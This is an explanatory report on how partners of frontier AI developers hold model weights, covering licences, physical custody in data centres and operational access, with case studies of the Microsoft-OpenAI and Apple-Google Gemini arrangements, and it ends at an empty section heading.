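# Legal rights, physical custody and operational access: three ways partners hold frontier model weights

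## What model weights are and what it takes to use them

Model weights are the learned numbers inside an artificial intelligence model. During training, a company runs huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network and gradually adjusts the network's numbers to improve its outputs. The finished weights, the network's design and the code that runs it together make up the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of the day), but they usually give partners some rights or access to them. Cloud companies run the models in their data centres, large investors negotiate licences, and at least one government laboratory runs a model on its own supercomputer.

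When people say these partners "have the weights", they may mean that a partner has a legal right to the model, stores a copy, or can decrypt a copy and run it. Any one of these can be true without the others. Each partner that stores a copy or can unlock one adds a place where a thief could steal weights that, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who obtains usable weights can remove the model's safeguards and share the result, and the developer can neither monitor that copy nor withdraw it.

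### Weights as files

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. The input supplies some of these numbers, and the weights supply the rest. Inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output, does not change the weights. The weights are stored on disk as ordinary files, usually split into many parts for convenience.

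Model weights are easier to locate than most of what an AI company knows because a single object contains them, and one can ask where each copy is and who can open it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the know-how behind a model, by contrast, as scattered across source code, documents, conversations and human expertise.

The size of the file follows from two numbers:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

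A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (here, individual weights), each stored in 1 byte, would be a file of about 1 terabyte, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. The file would be about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter and about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte.

Kimi K2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, closely matches the hypothetical one. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* page lists 1 trillion parameters in total, of which the model uses 32 billion at each step. The rest must still be available, because the next step may use a different set. NVIDIA reports that K2's successor, Kimi K3, uses 4-bit weights. The sizes of closed models are mostly estimates. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, wrote in its report on securing model weights that some frontier models were already 1 terabyte or larger. *Confidential Inference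 Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models on other firms' computers, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

### Why a copy leaves the original in place

Copying a file means reading its bytes and writing the same bytes somewhere else. The original does not change, so a developer whose weights have leaked won't find anything missing and can keep serving customers from the same machines.

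The size of model weights offers some protection against theft, but it is limited. Copying 1 terabyte over an otherwise idle network link of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A transfer that large should stand out to anyone watching for it, and a developer can also restrict output to make copying impractically slow. RAND has proposed letting researchers run their own code on the weights only inside a system whose total output stays below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take over a century. However, a thief might settle for a compressed copy, since 4-bit versions of models still perform decently, and RAND advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

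These protections don't help where staff can read the files directly, and RAND called copying trivial in that case. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, because nobody can establish how many further copies exist.

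Developers themselves also keep several copies of a model's weights. Even under the third of RAND's five security levels, which is fairly strict, a company may keep separate copies for training, research and production. If one copy is less secure, a thief can take it, however well the company guards the others.

### What a usable copy needs

Weights alone do nothing. To get answers out of them, an organisation needs several other things.

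- The model's design, or architecture, which fixes the order and layout of the calculations. Without it the file is a heap of numbers with no instructions for combining them.
- The tokenizer, a component that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and gives each a number. A model fed by the wrong tokenizer receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense.
- Inference code, the program that loads the weights, carries out the calculations and turns the resulting numbers back into text.
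- Suitable processors, with enough memory between them to hold all the weights at once.
- The decryption key, or permission to use it, if the file is encrypted.

For a published model, a single command handles most of this setup. The launch command in *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4*, a page on running one of Mistral's models, specifies the weights, the tokenizer, the configuration and loading formats, and a split of the work across eight processors. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have to find or rebuild the equivalents. RAND did not consider this much of an obstacle. It listed only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights, computing power and the architecture, and noted that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Far more people in a company need to know the architecture than need access to the weights, and an engineer can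 take it out of the company simply by remembering it.

Processors are a more substantial hurdle. According to the *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a widely used inference program, the smallest practical set-up for running Kimi K2 at 1 byte per parameter with long inputs is 16 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the requirement. vLLM's *mistralai/Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* page lists eight H200 chips for the 1-byte version of that 675-billion-parameter model and four of the newer B200s for the 4-bit version. Most individuals cannot afford hardware on this scale, but a company can rent it and a state can buy it. The need for processors therefore slows down a casual thief but hardly hinders the attackers that developers fear most.

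An organisation that has the encrypted weights file, the model's design, the code and enough processors still cannot run the model without the decryption key. RAND recommended encryption of at least 256-bit strength from its second security level upward, and no existing computer can guess a key of that length.

### One copy, from training to use

Plaintext weights are weights in unencrypted form, whatever numbers they contain. A single copy changes between plaintext and encrypted form on its way to a customer-facing service. The table traces that copy's route, assuming the developer encrypts it wherever it normally can.

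| Stage | Where the copy is | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Processor memory in the training cluster | Plaintext |
| Just after training | The developer's own storage | Plaintext until the developer encrypts it |
| Storage | Cloud storage or backup drives | Encrypted |
| Transfer | A network link or a shipped drive | Encrypted |
| Arrival | The disk of the serving machine | Encrypted |
| Loading | The serving machine's main memory, or the AI processor itself | Decryption takes place here |
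| Inference | The AI processor's memory | Plaintext |

Training usually ends with unencrypted weights in the developer's storage, and encrypting them creates a new file without removing the original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers of especially dangerous models to then destroy the unencrypted version, because it is easier to steal than the encrypted one.

An encrypted weight file can travel fairly freely, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for it than for the machine that will decrypt it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for the strictest setting anyone has drawn up, would move the largest transfers off the network and onto encrypted physical media. The key travels separately and is often kept in a key management system, a service that guards keys and carries out decryption requests only for those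 its rules authorise. Hardly anyone ever sees the key itself, so in practice access depends on whose requests the service will accept.

Weights ordinarily have to be decrypted before a processor can multiply them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them not yet mature enough for inference at the necessary scale and speed. The weights therefore stay in plaintext in the processor's memory for a long time. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in that memory, points out that a served model stays unchanged across millions of requests, and that inference, unlike training, is spread over rented processors, shared data centres and many locations. Each group of processors serving the model has its own plaintext copy, so a popular model can be in plaintext in many buildings at once, some of which belong to partners.

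### Legal right, physical custody, operational access

A legal right is an enforceable entitlement to receive, use, modify or build on a model, whether or not anyone has delivered a copy. Physical custody is control of the machines or storage media that contain a copy, encrypted or not. An organisation with custody of another's weights is a host. An organisation has operational access if its staff or systems can have the weights decrypted and run under the organisation's own control.

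Suppose an invented developer, Tamarind, has three partners, and each has exactly one of these.

Ashby, an investor, has a contract that entitles it to a copy of Tamarind's newest model and to build products on it, but Tamarind has not yet delivered the copy. Ashby's lawyers can demand it and, if Tamarind refuses, go to court. Until the copy arrives, Ashby's servers hold none of the model's weights, so its engineers cannot use the model and an intruder could not steal it from those servers.

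Brandt runs a storage business and keeps an encrypted backup of Tamarind's model weights on Brandt's drives. The contract forbids any use beyond storage, and only Tamarind's staff can get the file decrypted. Brandt could copy the file, delete it, or hand the drive to a stranger, but neither Brandt nor the stranger could run the model. A stolen copy would still be a risk, because it would become readable if the key later leaked, and Tamarind cannot re-encrypt a copy it does not control.

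Corso is an engineering contractor that used to tune Tamarind's serving software. Its contract and any right to use the model ended last Friday, but nobody at Tamarind cancelled its engineers' credentials. They can still log in to machines in Tamarind's own data centre, run the model with their own code, leave out the content filters and ask it anything. Corso stores no copy of the weights and has no right to use them, yet it is the only one of the three that can use the model tomorrow morning. Whether it could also take a copy of the weights depends on how Tamarind built the interface, since some interfaces let people run a model without reading its files. If someone at Tamarind remembers that the credentials are still active, the company can end this access in a minute by cancelling them.

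Partners usually hold weights in more than one of these senses, and the public record is often clear about one but not another. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the American government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. A machine must have a model's weights in its memory to run the model, so the laboratory had physical custody of a copy. It did not state how the weights got there, who could authorise their decryption, or what its licence allowed. It is reasonable to guess that the laboratory also had operational access, because it manages the classified machine, but the announcement does not prove this. Any count of weight holders needs a rule for such cases.

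Unlike Brandt's backup drive, a machine that runs inference holds plaintext weights in memory. If the host owns and physically controls that machine, its administrators may be able to read the weights unless confidential computing, a set of processor features that isolate data in use, prevents this.

### Customers who send prompts

Most organisations that use a frontier model have no legal rights to, physical custody of or operational access to its weights. They have query access, which means they can send inputs to the model and receive outputs but have no control of its weights. The developer or a cloud company runs the model on its machines and sends back only the output. A customer that cancels its subscription keeps no part of the model.

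Customers who use a model through a cloud company do not hold its weights. One of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's examples of this arrangement is Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models over the internet. A bank that sends prompts through Bedrock is an end user, no matter how many it sends. Whether Amazon holds the weights is a separate question.

Corso's engineers and the bank's staff might type the same words and get the same reply, but the bank's request goes through whatever filters and monitoring the provider has installed, and the provider can refuse it or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had misused its Claude models, which it could do because the models run on a closed system that it oversees. Someone running the weights under their own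 control can bypass such safeguards.

Query access carries its own risk because a customer can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. This gives the customer new weights that reproduce some of the original model's abilities, but not a copy of the original weights. RAND recommended that developers watch for distillation and block it.

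## Licences: what a partner is entitled to

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. For AI models, it is usually a few clauses in a much longer commercial contract. Ashby, the invented investor that can demand Tamarind's newest model but has not yet received it, has a licence. So does a shop that may put Tamarind's chatbot on its website and do nothing else with it. The individual terms of a licence determine what a partner can claim.

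### The terms of a model licence

Ashby's contract covers "Tamarind's newest model". That could mean the newest when Ashby signed or when Ashby asks, which might be two models later. It is also unclear whether the contract covers versions that Tamarind saved partway through training, or models that its researchers use internally and never sell. A sensible investor would also list the architecture, the tokenizer and the inference code in the contract.

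The contract then limits what Ashby may do with the model. Ashby might be allowed to build the model into its products but not to sell direct access to it. The contract can also limit the developer. Apple's contract with Google reportedly bars Google from training future models on Apple users' data, according to The Next Web's *Apple rebuilt Siri on Google's AI and Nvidia's chips*.

Permission to run a model does not automatically include permission to change it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, produces new weights that retain most of the original's abilities. Developers usually forbid customers to distil a rival model from theirs, but they can sell the right to do it. The contract then has to settle who owns the new model and whether the partner may keep it after the licence ends.

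A licence's delivery term determines whether and when a partner entitled to use the weights receives a copy. Tamarind might owe Ashby the files within thirty days of finishing training, or only on request. It might never owe them if it can meet its obligations by running the model for Ashby on Tamarind's own machines. Two partners with equally broad rights of use can therefore differ in whether they have the weights on their servers.

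An exclusive licence stops the developer from granting the same rights to anyone else. A right to sublicense lets the partner pass some of its own rights to others, such as a subsidiary or the company whose data centre it rents. Those organisations can then gain legal rights without signing a new agreement with the developer.

Licences can end on a fixed date or after an event such as a takeover or an unpaid bill. The partner may then have to return or delete its copies. Developers tend to ask for deletion and a signed statement confirming it, because a partner could copy a drive before returning it. The licence also needs to cover backups and fine-tuned versions explicitly to avoid later disputes.

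### Trade secrets and copyright

A contract binds only the parties to it. If someone steals the weights from Ashby, Tamarind needs rights it can enforce against strangers, and trade secret law is the best fit.

The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information as a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily work it out. The weights of a closed frontier model easily meet both conditions if the developer guards them. The information can be produced by a person or a machine, and the owner doesn't have to register it. The European Union adopted a similar test in the same year.

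A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it with partners who have a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no such duty loses the property right in it. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to put confidentiality and security terms into every licence. If Tamarind let a partner keep unencrypted weights on an open server, a thief's lawyers would argue that Tamarind had not taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

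Trade secret law has two gaps that matter for weights. First, it allows people to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. A competitor may therefore train an equally good model from scratch. Unlicensed distillation is harder to classify, because the customer can call it reverse engineering and the developer can reply that the terms of service forbade it. Second, the law offers limited help after a leak. The developer can sue whoever leaked the file, but once thousands of strangers have downloaded it, the information is no longer secret and a court cannot make it secret again.

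Copyright would survive publication of the weights, but it is unclear whether weights qualify for it, because American copyright protects original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the plain listings in a telephone directory and rejected the idea that hard work alone earns copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose applicant had named a machine as its sole author. These rulings are relevant to weights because an optimisation algorithm sets the numbers in a model, and nobody at the company chooses them individually.

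A developer would answer that its engineers shaped the result by choosing the data, the design and the training goals. It could add that American law defines a computer program broadly enough to include instructions that a computer uses only indirectly. A sceptic would reply that the engineers chose a method, which copyright does not cover, and could not foresee the numbers it produced. The answer may also differ by country. Britain's copyright act of 1988 provided for computer-generated works with no human author, and gave the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements. Inference code is an easier case, since copyright covers software that people write.

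Uncertainty about whether copyright protects model weights matters less between a developer and its partner, because a partner that has promised not to copy the weights must keep that promise either way. It matters most for third parties who have made no such promise.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: the October 2025 terms

Microsoft has the best-documented legal right to another company's frontier models. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that it had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistant, and that the contract ran through 2030. Microsoft did not explain what "inclusive of model" covered.

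The two companies gave more detail on 28 October 2025, when they announced a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the terms in almost identical words. Several terms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Under the agreement, OpenAI declares when it has reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts verifies the declaration.

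Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's "models and products" run through 2032. They cover models that OpenAI develops after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not specify. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research last until the panel verifies AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever comes first. Microsoft may also pursue AGI itself. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, its models are subject to limits on computing power, which the companies described as well above what leading models then required. These limits would make little sense unless Microsoft could build on OpenAI's technology as well as run it.

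The wording that separates research IP from other IP is difficult. The companies defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and gave the example of "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The next sentence begins with "Beyond that" and excludes from research IP the model architecture, model weights, inference code, fine-tuning code and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. It ends with "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights".

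The weights of a model that OpenAI sells to the public are fairly clearly not research IP, so the earlier cut-off does not affect them. If the panel had verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would have lost its right to learn OpenAI's newest training methods but kept its right to the weights of the models on sale. The companies gave no separate end date for these non-research rights. The 2032 date for models most likely applies, because a right to a model would be worth very little without its weights.

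Suppose OpenAI trains a model and uses it only inside the company. The model is research IP because it fits the companies' own example, but the companies also excluded model weights from research IP. Whether this model's weights count as research IP depends on what the companies mean by "Beyond that".

The exclusion could cover the weights of all models except the internal ones just mentioned. Kestrel's weights would then stay in the research category, and Microsoft's right to them would end when AGI is verified or after 2030. Alternatively, the exclusion could cover the weights of every OpenAI model. Microsoft would then lose its right to the research behind Kestrel at the cut-off but keep its right to the weights.

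The first interpretation fits the passage better. If a model's architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code are all excluded, the words "models intended for internal deployment" describe almost nothing. However, the exclusion refers to "model weights" without qualification, as a lawyer for Microsoft would certainly point out. The disagreement makes little difference before the cut-off, since Microsoft has some right to Kestrel under either interpretation. The 2025 terms therefore covered unreleased models, at least for a time.

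The word "intended" leaves unclear what happens if OpenAI builds Kestrel for internal use and later sells it. Kestrel would then presumably join the "models and products" that Microsoft can use through 2032, so OpenAI's decision about whether to release a model could change how long Microsoft's right to it lasts.

Readers at the time interpreted the terms differently. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, found the split unclear and asked whether Microsoft kept both types of IP on different terms. The Decoder described architectures and weights as exceptions to which Microsoft still had rights, which matches the wording. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* said that Microsoft would have "under-the-hood access" to OpenAI's models only until 2030 or AGI. For released models this is close to backwards, because "under-the-hood access"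 would normally mean access to weights and code, which are outside the category that ends early.

The companies did not specify in the October terms whether OpenAI must send Microsoft a file, how soon after training it must do so, or whether Microsoft has to ask. The two sides appear to have argued about something close to this. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's under-the-hood access was one of the main sticking points in the 2025 talks, though that phrase could mean weights, research methods or both. The article is evidence of a disagreement over entitlement, but it does not identify any model or file that OpenAI had withheld or establish what OpenAI had handed over.

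### What changed in April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the companies announced an amended agreement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft again published matching accounts, which were much shorter than the earlier ones. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is now non-exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

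The end of exclusivity does not reduce Microsoft's own right to use the models. PPC Land points out that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft. A cloud company that sells OpenAI's products has not necessarily received such rights, because a contract to run a model for OpenAI's customers can be far narrower than Microsoft's licence.

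The table compares the published terms that bear on the models.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Rights through 2032 | Licence through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Models developed after AGI | Included, with safety guardrails | No mention |
| Research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | No mention |
| Internal-only models | Part of research IP | No mention |
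| Weights, architecture and code | Microsoft keeps its rights | No separate mention |
| Building AGI with OpenAI's IP | Subject to computing limits before AGI | No mention |
| Panel to verify AGI | Yes | No mention |
| Delivery of copies | No mention | No mention |
| Sublicensing | No mention | No mention |
| Return or deletion | No mention | No mention |

The gaps in the right-hand column are hard to interpret. An amendment usually leaves unchanged terms in force, so the research rights and the expert panel may have survived. But the companies said they wanted to simplify their partnership, and they may have dropped these terms without listing them.

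The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that the amended agreement removes the AGI clause entirely. The companies' own accounts confirm only that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. The article also said the old clause required Microsoft to determine whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but under the October terms OpenAI would declare AGI and the panel would verify it. It is therefore unclear what happened to the clause.

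Unreleased models are the most important gap in any count of who has rights to what. In 2025 the companies treated internal-only models as research IP, separate from "models and products". If they used the terms the same way in 2026, the sentence about the licence does not cover Kestrel, and Microsoft would have a right to it only if the older research terms are still in force.

The full contracts could answer these questions, and stock market listings sometimes make such contracts public. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had submitted its registration papers confidentially to the American regulator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has since postponed its listing to next year.

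Anthropic made its own filing public on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counted 33 attached exhibits and highlighted their financial terms. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent. Such an investment does not by itself entitle anyone to a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, as Hindustan Times noted, but a reseller needs permission to sell access, which is a narrower right than receiving the weights.

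### Apple's access to Gemini

Apple's arrangement with Google is harder to describe, because the companies have published little and most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next Foundation Models, the models behind its Apple Intelligence features, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). The features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing users' requests in data centres. The statement contained nothing about a licence, copies of the weights or distillation.

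According to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that the companies had structured the deal as a cloud computing contract under which Apple would pay Google several billion dollars over time. The newspaper cited one person familiar with the agreement. DeepLearning.AI's news summary, *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, reported the Financial Times' finding as a cloud contract "rather than a license". MacRumors and 9to5Mac do not draw that contrast in their accounts, and DeepLearning.AI may have added it.

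Even if the contrast is accurate, it doesn't fully settle what Apple is entitled to, because a single contract, whatever its title, can cover both computing services and permission to modify a model. An ordinary cloud service would have given Apple only query access, but reports from March 2026 suggest that it got considerably more.

The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* reported that "Apple has complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities". Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini to answer as Apple wanted and use its access to produce smaller models, including some that could run on Apple's devices. The account of this access came from one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

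Other outlets relayed more of The Information's reporting on the distillation. According to MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, Apple gives Gemini a series of tasks, collects its answers and an account of its reasoning, and trains a smaller model on both. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* added that the smaller model can also learn to imitate the internal computations Gemini uses to reach an answer, which can be more effective than copying the answers alone.

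These techniques require different levels of access. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers, although developers often hide or shorten the reasoning. Normally, only whoever runs the model can see its internal computations, so Apple would need to run Gemini itself or have Google record the computations and send them. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* observed that Apple is paying for what Chinese AI companies are allegedly doing in secret. The copying technique may be much the same, but Apple's licence makes its use legitimate.

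The evidence that Apple has a copy of Gemini depends heavily on what "its" refers to in The Information's sentence. Apple is the subject, so the natural reading is that the data centres belong to Apple. Gruber (2026), a commentator on Apple, read it that way and considered Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in its own Private Cloud Compute data centres the biggest sign of a deep partnership.

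MacRumors reordered the sentence to say that Google gave Apple complete access to Gemini "in its own data centers", where "its" could equally mean Google's. None of these retellings adds independent evidence. The original wording favours Apple's data centres, but it is one source's description in a single sentence, so a count of weight holders should not treat it as confirmation.

Reports also disagree about where the finished product runs. DeepLearning.AI's summary, which relied largely on Bloomberg, described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model that Google had modified for Apple's servers, and said a more capable successor might run on Google's. In June, The Next Web placed a 1.2-trillion-parameter model based on Gemini in Google's cloud. The plans may have changed in between, or one of the reports may be wrong.

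MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports on-the-record statements by two Apple executives in June 2026. Software chief Craig Federighi said that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of its new models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Subramanya's statement confirms that Apple distilled from Gemini's outputs, but it does not show that Apple has Gemini's weights, because Google could have generated the outputs on its own machines. Federighi's statement doesn't rule out that Apple has the weights, since Apple could hold a version of Gemini that Google's customers never use.

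The fifth and most capable of the new models, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. It is less certain that Apple distilled this one from Gemini too. The Next Web and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, both describe all five models as distilled from Gemini. But The Next Web also describes all five as custom-built for Apple's own chips, while Apple reports in its technical overview that it optimised Cloud Pro for NVIDIA's.

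In the same overview, Apple wrote that its models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, but it did not identify the foundation. Apple may have modified Google's model by starting from Gemini's weights, or built a new one by training the foundation from scratch with Gemini only as a teacher. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* refers only to "the technologies behind" Gemini, which could mean either.

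In these statements, neither company has confirmed that Google delivered Gemini's weights to Apple, that Apple can run Gemini in its own data centres, or that the deal is a cloud contract instead of a licence. They also haven't explained what happens to Apple's distilled models if the partnership ends.

### Rights without copies, and copies without rights

A licence is poor evidence that a partner has a copy of a model's weights. Microsoft's rights extend to models that OpenAI will release through 2032, and OpenAI has not yet trained many of them, so there are no weights to hold. Even for a finished model, the licence would not prove that Microsoft had received the weights. Better evidence is that Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models on Azure.

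The opposite mismatch can arise when a licence expires but the partner still has the files. The published terms don't specify what Microsoft must do with its copies after 2032. The partnership could also end early. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business* relayed a CNBC report on a document in which OpenAI warned investors that Microsoft might modify or terminate the two companies' commercial relationship. An OpenAI spokesperson called this a standard disclosure, and OpenAI's stated concern was money and computing power. But ending the partnership would also raise the question of what happens to the weights.

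If Tamarind's licence to Ashby expired after delivery, Ashby would have to stop using the model and, under most well-drafted contracts, delete it. Ashby's duty of confidentiality would normally continue, so if it kept running the model, Tamarind could sue for breach of contract and misuse of a trade secret. A lawsuit would not itself delete Ashby's copies, and although Tamarind's auditors could check that a particular drive was empty, they could not rule out copies on other drives. They might also miss a backup that Ashby's own staff had forgotten, and an intruder could steal that copy years after Ashby lost the right to use it.

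Tamarind has a stronger position if it kept control of the decryption key, since it can refuse further requests and leave Ashby with an unreadable file. Refusing does not affect plaintext copies Ashby has already made or models it has distilled.

Distilled models are particularly hard to take back. Apple has put models it refined with Gemini's outputs onto customers' phones and computers. If its agreement with Google ended, Apple could stop querying Gemini the same day and delete any copy of Gemini in its data centres. Removing the smaller models from customers' devices would take much more work, and it is not public whether the contract would require it.

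## Physical custody: who stores the copies

Every copy of a model's weights is on machines in a building that several companies may help run. Custody of the weights depends on whose staff can get at the disks and the running servers. News reports about a data-centre deal usually name only one or two of the companies and rarely explain what each one does.

### The layers of a data centre

Suppose Tamarind, the invented developer, rents servers to run its newest model. Up to four organisations may then have a role at the site.

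| Layer | What it does | What its staff can normally touch | Custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Provides the building, power, cooling and guards | Doors, cables and cooling pipes | Usually not |
| Owner of the servers | Pays for the machines and may lease them out | Nothing, if it only collects rent | Not from ownership alone |
| Operator | Installs, repairs and restarts the machines | Disks and running servers | Yes |
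| Tenant | Runs its own software on the machines | Its own files and programs | Yes, of the copies it loads |

The operator is the most important host because its technicians replace failed drives and can usually restart a server or load software on it remotely. Tamarind, the tenant, also has custody, but it is the developer, so it doesn't count as an outside organisation with a copy.

The landlord and the owner are harder to classify. In a building that rents space to many firms, each customer's servers normally stand in a locked cage, and the landlord's staff have no accounts on them. The staff could cut the power, or break into the cage and take a drive, but an intruder could do the same. However, many landlords also sell a repair service, and their technicians open the cages and handle the equipment. A landlord that does this routinely is doing part of the operator's job and should count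 as a host.

A finance company that owns the servers might never visit the site. But if the operator stops paying and the finance company repossesses the machines, it gains physical custody of the drives and whatever is still on them.

One organisation often has several roles. A large cloud company that builds its own data centre is landlord, owner and operator. It may also rent servers from a smaller operator when it runs short of its own, and put a developer's model on them. Both companies then have custody, although the developer may have a contract with only one of them.

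### What a host can do with its copy

A host that stores only an encrypted file can't read it, but can tell roughly how big the model is, because encryption barely changes a file's length. Developers of closed models usually keep that size private.

Large storage systems spread files over many drives, so a single drive may hold only some pieces of the weights file. Someone who takes one drive could therefore have only a fraction of an encrypted model, which is nearly useless.

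A running server is a much bigger risk because its weights are in plaintext. How easily the operator can read them depends on what Tamarind rents. If Tamarind rents virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one, the operator's software runs underneath Tamarind's and can ordinarily read everything in the virtual machines' memory. If Tamarind rents whole physical servers and installs its own operating system, the operator has no login, but it still controls the room, the hardware and often a small management chip that can restart the server and change its basic software. Reading the weights would take more skill and leave more traces in this case, but the operator's staff would have plenty of time alone with the machine.

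Confidential computing can block many of these routes. Without it, Tamarind relies on the operator's honesty and on how well the operator vets and monitors its staff.

Turning the server off removes the plaintext weights, because processor memory loses its contents soon after the power is cut. A thief who unplugs a server and takes it away gets only what is on its disks. The weights are therefore most exposed while the server is running the model for customers.

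### Why serving multiplies copies

A 2,000-word prompt takes up about 12 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, tens of millions of times more. Because sending prompts takes far less bandwidth than sending weights, providers keep a copy of the weights next to every set of processors that answers requests.

The number of copies grows with each region, cluster and group of processors a provider adds. A provider that serves customers in Europe and Asia will usually want machines in both, to shorten delays and to satisfy customers whose data must stay in one place. Each region may have more than one cluster, which is a large set of connected processors. Within a cluster, the processors work in groups, and each group holds one complete copy of the weights, split across its processors. A provider adds groups to handle more traffic, since each group can answer only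 so many requests at once.

copies in memory = regions × clusters per region × groups per cluster

If Tamarind serves its model from 4 regions, with 2 clusters in each region and 50 groups in each cluster, it has 400 plaintext copies in memory at once. Each region also needs a stored copy to load from, and each cluster probably keeps one nearby so that servers can restart quickly. That adds 12 copies on disk. Many servers keep another copy on their own drives, so the total could be far higher.

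A single host may hold all of these copies. If one cloud company operates the four regions, Tamarind has 412 copies outside its own buildings, but only one outside organisation has custody of them. Tamarind has to trust each company that hosts copies, and a larger number of copies gives each host more work to protect them and leaves more to clean up afterwards. When Tamarind retires the model, the copies in memory disappear as soon as the servers load something else, but those on disk remain until someone deletes them.

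### What a list of regions proves

Cloud companies publish lists of the regions in which customers can use each model. These lists show where the company accepts requests, which may not be where the weights are stored. A customer in Frankfurt can send a prompt to a Frankfurt address, and the cloud company can pass it to processors in Ireland or Sweden and return the answer. Amazon and Microsoft both sell versions of this routing because it lets them use spare processors wherever they are.

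The terms attached to a region are better evidence than its name on the list.

| What the cloud company offers | What follows about copies |
|---|---|
| Processing guaranteed to stay in the named region | At least one copy is in that region when the model is running |
| Processing anywhere within a wider area, such as the European Union | At least one copy is somewhere in that area |
| Processing anywhere in the world | At least one copy is somewhere |
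| The region is missing from the list | Nothing |

A cloud company's guarantee that it processes prompts within a region is strong evidence that there is a copy of the weights in that region. If a prompt never leaves Frankfurt, for example, the weights that process it must be there too. The guarantee could be false, but the company would then be breaking a promise that banks and governments take seriously.

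A region's absence from the list is weak evidence that it holds no copy, since the cloud company might keep a backup there, use it to handle traffic from elsewhere, or be preparing to open it.

Even a precise map of copies would not show who operates the machines. A model listed in twelve cloud regions normally has one outside host, the cloud company. But local companies operate Amazon's regions in mainland China, so a model sold there would probably have an additional host. A cloud company can also sell access to a model that runs on the developer's own machines, in which case the list of regions might not correspond to any outside copy.

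### SpaceX and Anthropic

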